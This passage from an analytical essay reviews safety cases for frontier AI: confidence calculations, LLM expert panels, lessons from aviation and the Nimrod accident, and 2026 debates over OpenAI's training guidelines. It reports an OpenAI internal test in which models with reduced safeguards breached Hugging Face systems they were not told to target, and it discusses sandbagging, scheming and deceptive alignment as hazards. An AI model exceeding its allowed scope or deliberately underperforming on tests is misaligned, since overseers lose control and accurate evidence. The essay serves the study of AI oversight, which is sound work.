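Many specialists doubt that such numbers mean anything. In 2017, Graydon and Holloway published a review of twelve methods for calculating confidence. They changed the inputs of published examples to see whether the results still made sense. Bloomfield and Rushby recount a case in which a system's safety depended on having a complete list of hazards. When Graydon and Holloway cut confidence in the list from 99.9% to 0.01%, confidence in the system's safety fell only from 90% to 86%. They concluded that the methods needed further validation before anyone used them to help decide whether to put a critical system into service.

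Bloomfield and Rushby reply that this could not happen in Assurance 2.0, because assessors calculate confidence only after judging the argument sound, and nobody would accept a list of hazards that was almost certainly incomplete. Their formula would also have given a result close to zero. This answers the example, but it relies heavily on the earlier judgement that the argument is sound. Someone still has to decide when the evidence is strong enough to treat a claim as true, and Barrett and colleagues note that Assurance 2.0 sets no threshold for that.

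Practitioners are sceptical too. Of the 19 people Diemert and colleagues interviewed, 13 had a negative opinion of quantitative methods, one had a positive opinion, and five had no opinion or gave unclear answers. Some thought a baseless number was worse than none because people would trust it. Others did not see how they could defend a figure such as 86% to a regulator, or how experts could reliably turn what they know into the inputs these methods need. However, 11 of the 13 critics knew of the methods but had never used them on a real system, and the interviewers recruited participants from their own professional networks. The interviews are good evidence that these methods are not widely used, but weaker evidence that they do not work.

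Bloomfield and Rushby defend the numbers mainly as a way to compare arguments and decide where more work would help. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022), the version that Barrett and colleagues applied, they recommend the numbers mainly for less critical systems. Barrett and colleagues agree, and their example shows how a comparison might work. Refuting the doubt about slow detection would raise confidence in C2.2.1 from 17% to 25%, while refuting the doubt about managers ignoring the emergency protocol would raise it only to 20%. This favours working on detection first, although the ranking depends on invented inputs. The sum of doubts cannot rank the two options, because it gives zero in both cases.

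Assurance 2.0 also has a numerical test for a piece of evidence, which compares how likely the evidence is if the claim is true with how likely it is if the claim is false. Suppose a weak model would score below the threshold 95% of the time, but a dangerous model would also do so half the time because of poor elicitation. A low score is then only 1.9 times as likely from the weak model, so it is weak evidence of safety. Two reviewers of DeepMind's safety case tried this kind of weighing. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, it made them examine the evidence from different angles, but they found the outputs "not directly useful".

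### Asking language models for the inputs

All these calculations require initial probabilities, and many claims have no data from which to estimate them. Barrett and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own over several rounds. They had no human experts, so they used 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and assigned them 40 roles such as economist and policy analyst. They stopped when the standard deviation of the estimates fell below 10 percentage points, or after five rounds if it did not. The final figure was an average weighted toward instances whose answers changed little between rounds.

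To validate the procedure, they ran it on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Metaculus posted the questions after December 1, 2023, and the model's training data ended in October 2023, so the model could not have learned the answers. The panel was better calibrated than the Metaculus forecasters, meaning that its probabilities were closer to how often the events happened. The forecasters also had information that was more recent, in some cases by more than six months.

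This is a limited test because a forecaster who gives nearly the same probability every time can be well calibrated without being able to tell likely events from unlikely ones. The panel did give less extreme probabilities than the humans. Success on general forecasting questions is also weak evidence of skill at judging a safety case.

Barrett and colleagues then asked the panel how likely each of the template's eight defeaters was to hold. The panel put seven of them between 62% and 73%, and the eighth, that a scheming model could get around fine-tuning, at 19%. Ten repeated runs gave similar answers, which Barrett and colleagues count as an advantage because outsiders can reproduce the result. But 50 copies of one model share the same blind spots, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 50 people with different training. If the estimates were accurate and the defeaters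 independent, the chance that none of them holds would be about 1 in 3,700. Barrett and colleagues expect developers to deal with most of the defeaters before finishing a real safety case. For now, they expect human experts to supply the estimates, alone or with help from language models.

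## What transfers from aviation, nuclear power and medical devices, and what does not

Goemans and colleagues took the safety case from older industries, but they warn that the existing literature offers "only a foundational methodology" and may not transfer well to frontier AI. This matters because the record of safety cases in those industries is a large part of the reason for using them in AI. Feakins and colleagues reason that AI developers should use safety cases because safety-critical industries have used them and their techniques can work for AI. If developers write a safety case for a model without using those techniques, a good record in nuclear power is no reason to trust it.

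The written argument does carry over, and it works as well for a neural network as for a reactor. A developer has to explain why a low test score means low risk, state its assumptions, record its doubts and give the document to people who will look for faults. Outsiders could challenge the missing step under C2.2 and DeepMind's assumption about stealth because the reasoning behind both was written down.

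Buhl and colleagues add that a safety case has to justify the thresholds in a company's safety framework (its general policy for managing the risks of its models) as well as show that the company followed the framework.

### Evidence from design

Feakins and colleagues' main complaint is that AI developers argue from tests on a finished model. Aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made decisions throughout development that reduced the chance of harm, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". Engineers do run tests, for example to see what a birdstrike does, but these are one part of a longer argument. In the template, most of the support for C2.1 is test results and reasons to believe them.

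The template relies more on tests than an aircraft safety case does, partly because Goemans and colleagues wrote it for decisions about deployment, though they accept that earlier decisions need assurance too. The technologies also differ. An engineer can calculate the load at which a wing will fail before anyone builds it, but nobody can work out exactly what a model will be able to do from its training data and training method. Developers can still record decisions that reduce risk, such as removing information about biological weapons from the training data. This is harder for cyber risk because the dangerous skills overlap with ordinary programming, which developers want their models to learn.

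Feakins and colleagues offer an alternative in GSN. Its top goal is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact, and it covers two hazardous events: a model helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and deceptive alignment, where a model only appears to share its developers' aims. For each event, the developer argues separately about controls during development, at deployment and afterwards, with evidence for each stage.

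In the weapons example, there is too much training data for the developer to remove all the dangerous information it contains. The developer therefore uses human feedback to train the model to refuse dangerous requests. Some requests will still get through, so the developer adds deliberative alignment, which trains the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. A named risk owner then decides whether to accept the remaining risk, including side effects such as a model that flatters its users.

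This covers more of a model's lifecycle than the template does, but it still depends on tests to show that the controls work. It is mostly an argument about safeguards, so it cannot replace an inability argument for a developer who wants to claim that a model is harmless without safeguards. It is closer to what the developer would need once that claim has failed.

### Hazards and the amount of assurance

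In older industries, a safety case rests on a hazard analysis. Engineers define the system, list the events that could cause harm, and estimate how likely and how severe each one is. They record the results in a hazard log, where they can link each unacceptable hazard to the actions it requires. The template's nearest equivalent to a hazard analysis is its choice of risk models.

The outside reviewers of DeepMind's safety case looked for these supporting documents. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, the case lacked a system definition, which left it unclear what DeepMind was claiming to be safe. It also lacked a criticality classification, a rating of how serious a failure would be, so nothing determined how rigorous the case had to be.

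A developer could fix both omissions with existing methods. It is much harder to show that the list of hazards is complete. An infusion pump does only a few things, but a frontier model can attempt almost any task that involves text or software, and nobody fully understands how it works inside. Goemans and colleagues call the resulting uncertainty "perhaps the core challenge" for frontier AI safety cases.

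Very large harms cause another problem. Feakins and colleagues point out that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity in the risk assessment would appear to be infinite. They suggest using the British "as low as reasonably practicable" principle, with its test of gross disproportion. This may not help, because if the harm really is infinite, no finite cost is disproportionate to it.

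Older industries also have standards that set how much assurance is enough. DO-178C, the main standard for software in civil aircraft, has five levels based on the worst effect of a failure. The number of objectives the software must meet ranges from none, if it has no effect on safety, to 71, if its failure could be catastrophic. ISO 26262, for road vehicles, has four Automotive Safety Integrity Levels, which depend on how badly a failure could injure people, how often the dangerous situation arises and whether a driver could keep control.

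Feakins and colleagues would like similar standards for frontier AI, although they acknowledge long-standing reservations about integrity levels. They see a possible counterpart in the levels companies already use, such as Anthropic's AI Safety Levels and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels. But each company writes its own levels and can revise them.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* refers to "emerging" standards for managing AI risk, including ISO 42001, which covers how an organisation manages its AI work. A company could follow that standard closely and still not know how strong its argument for C1.1 has to be.

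### The edge of the system

Before engineers can list hazards, they have to decide what the system is. Long (2026), a doctoral student in the University of York's safety assurance community, explains this step in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*. The designer draws a boundary around the parts of the world that count as the system, usually those the designer controls, and treats everything else as its environment. Some risks go unaddressed if the boundary is too narrow, and the designer has to answer for risks they cannot control if it is too wide.

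The designer then sets an operational design domain, the conditions under which the system is supposed to be safe. For a driverless taxi, these might be the streets of one city in dry weather. Buhl and colleagues expect the equivalent for a frontier model to be open-ended use by many people. That is a legitimate context for a safety case, but it excludes very few uses.

Suppose a data analyst connects a model to a free public scaffold and uses it to look for flaws in a power company's software. If the developer assesses the model alone, it leaves out the scaffold that the attacker is also using. If it includes the scaffold, it has to take responsibility for software that it did not write and may never have seen. C8.1 includes any improvements the attacker could foreseeably make, so the developer has to forecast those improvements to decide where the system's boundary lies.

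Long argues that applying safety engineering to advanced AI quickly runs into unsolved scientific problems. He thinks these are the problems studied in agent foundations, the theoretical study of what agents are and how they pursue goals. For a cyber inability argument this seems a little pessimistic, since a developer can choose the system's boundary by convention and test the model with several scaffolds. The problem is worse for a model that can write new tools or start copies of itself, because the system can grow while it is running.

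### Adversaries

Long also notes that safety engineers usually assess harm from intended use. The template is almost entirely about misuse, which weakens some familiar safety arguments. Unlike a worn valve, an attacker may well search for the risk model that the developer left out, so ruling out the easiest attacks gives less reassurance about the rest than it would for accidents. Past failure rates are also less useful, because attackers change their methods when defenders improve.

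Engineers have traditionally dealt with deliberate attacks in security cases, which Feakins and colleagues say have historically been separate from safety cases despite efforts to combine the two. The template uses the format of a safety case to answer what is largely a security question, so computer security practice may be as relevant to it as aviation practice. Sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs badly on a test, takes the template further from both fields. A pump manufacturer has no equivalent problem, although its pumps may be faulty.

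### Why inability claims expire

An aircraft also changes after its first assessment, as parts wear out and engineers modify it, but its operator knows about most of those changes. A model can become more capable in practice while its developer does nothing, because other people build better scaffolds or spend more on each attempt. An old test score therefore becomes weaker evidence of what the model can do now.

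Buhl and colleagues deal with this in their safety case sketch by adding two buffers, one for a year of expected improvements from scaffolding and prompting, and one for a specified amount of further training. Once the model has used up either buffer, the developer must write a new case. The buffers are useful, but their size depends on a prediction about a fast-moving field.

Buffers do not help once models are too capable for the argument to hold. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that by late 2025 models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks about half the time, up from just over 10% in early 2024. AISI had also tested the first model able to complete some expert-level tasks. In the month that report came out, 13 months after the template, Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported for Bloomberg that OpenAI was planning on the assumption that new models could pose a "high" risk.

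Stronger evidence comes from 2026. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes internal cyber tests in which the company's models, running with reduced safeguards, compromised part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had not instructed them to target Hugging Face.

In August, OpenAI began rewriting its safety framework. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's Astra model had "neared" the company's critical threshold for cyber ability. eWeek (2026) uses the stronger word "Reach" in its headline, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, and reports that OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour.

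None of this evidence directly measures models on the template's scale. A model that solves half of the apprentice-level tasks does not necessarily outscore apprentices, OpenAI uses its own thresholds, and the Hugging Face incident did not involve critical infrastructure such as a power grid. But the incident did breach a real company's systems. A developer would struggle to argue that a technical non-expert using such models without safeguards would remain below apprentice level. An inability argument may still work for small or old models, but the strongest ones need an argument from safeguards or trustworthiness.

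### Keeping a safety case up to date

The usual remedy, familiar from older industries, is a dynamic safety case, which developers revise as the system and its surroundings change. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), which influenced Goemans and colleagues, describes the case as a "living document" that engineers update, review and reissue after each design change. It also calls for comparing the risk of updating a system with the risk of leaving it unchanged, since delay may leave a critical flaw in place.

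*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) calls for reassessment at regular intervals, after major changes, and whenever someone identifies a potential new risk. This is difficult with AI because reassessment is needed so often. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists retraining, new data, updated scaffolding and connections to new tools as changes that may invalidate old evidence.

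It proposes linking claims to safety performance indicators, which are measurements that people track while the system is in use. Some indicators have alert thresholds, so that a bad reading prompts a review. Each piece of evidence carries a date and a link to earlier versions of the system, so a reviewer can see whether a test result belongs to the current model. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes something similar for machines such as robots, using evidence from operation to strengthen, challenge or invalidate claims.

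DeepMind's reviewers want two additions to any safety case for an AI system in use. Re-evaluation triggers are events that require a new assessment, and validity boundaries are the conditions outside which the case no longer holds. For the cyber template, the triggers might look like this:

| Event | Where to start the review |
|---|---|
| Someone publishes a much better scaffold | C8.1, on whether testers matched the attacker's methods |
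| The developer updates the model | C7.1, the test score |
| Defenders report a new kind of attack | C2.2, then the list of risk models under C2.1 |
| The developer lets people download the model | C2.2, since nobody can now take every copy offline |

Developers have to keep comparing a model with the original threshold, even if they have shown that each version is about as safe as the one before. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* includes this kind of comparison between versions, which saves work and makes sense for a single small update. But the model in the earlier worked example solved 9 tasks, against 14 for an apprentice. If it gained one task with each update, it would reach the apprentice's level after five updates, even though no single update looked alarming.

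Better monitoring can show a developer that its inability claim has failed, but someone still has to withdraw the model or build safeguards, and commercial pressure is again a problem.

### Paper safety

Safety cases also fail in the industries that developed them. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, which BAE Systems had prepared for the Ministry of Defence. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the *Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the case was full of errors and had missed the key dangers. Many of those involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had been flying for about 30 years. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, had not checked the work properly.

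Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that only confirm what an organisation already wants to believe. They think AI developers risk the same failure if they write the case at the end, without a risk management process behind it. Having such a process may not be enough, because the Nimrod's safety case failed despite its industry's established methods, a hazard log and an outside adviser. The AI version of the Nimrod assumption is that the next model will be safe because earlier ones caused no disaster.

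Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, and they cite critics who say that the method creates a false sense of assurance. Most practitioners consider safety cases effective, but they are also the people who chose to work with them.

### OpenAI's guidelines and the dispute in 2026

By 2026 developers were applying the idea to training as well as deployment. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of ability brings new complexity.

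According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 for a Chinese financial news site, the review process is the most developed part of OpenAI's guidelines. Once the training team has written its safety case, another team member looks for holes in it and writes a dissent with a separate assessment of the risk, and the training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. The leader in charge of the run is accountable for the case, which counts in their performance review. Auditors get enough access to check the case, and if someone finds a problem that might invalidate it, the company starts a plan to pause all the affected runs.

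These rules answer several criticisms from safety engineers. The work starts before the model is finished, someone is assigned to look for defeaters, and there is a trigger for stopping. The written dissent might also have helped with the Nimrod, where people who should have been critical were not. However, the dissenter and the leaders with vetoes all work for the company that wants to train the model. A nuclear operator must also satisfy a regulator that can refuse permission. 卜 reports that OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice and expected to revise them.

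Alek Westover of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, thinks even outside review would not be enough. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) considers a system in which a company must convince independent auditors that a model is safe, or halt development until it has met their concerns. He mainly objects that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would therefore have to rely on unprincipled judgement, under heavy pressure to let progress continue. He expects companies to carry on dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval".

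A defender of safety cases could reply that the burden of proof solves this problem. If nobody can make a convincing case, the auditors should refuse approval and the company should stop. Westover does not dispute the rule but doubts that auditors would apply it. The Nimrod review supports his doubt, since reviewers approved a poor safety case for a much better understood machine.

Westover also objects that judging a model at deployment is too late, because someone could steal a dangerous model, or the methods for building it, before its release. OpenAI's guidelines partly avoid this objection because they apply during training, but they would not help if thieves took the methods and trained a model themselves.

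Supporters usually make more modest claims for safety cases. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* gives three reasons for using them: they make developers state their reasoning, they adapt as the technology changes, and they put the burden on the developer. The experts surveyed for that post disagreed about whether safety cases would have a strong positive effect. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues at AISI, presents them as a way for developers to turn the plans in their safety frameworks into action. A company that uses a safety case to find mistakes in its own thinking can get all of these benefits, even if the case is too weak to justify a release.

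Westover would also like researchers to develop risk assessment into a mature science, but in the meantime he wants simple legal limits, such as a ban on using any model less than six months old for AI research. This is close to the prescriptive regulation that safety cases were meant to improve on. A company could obey such a limit and still build something dangerous, but an inspector could check compliance without judging an argument.
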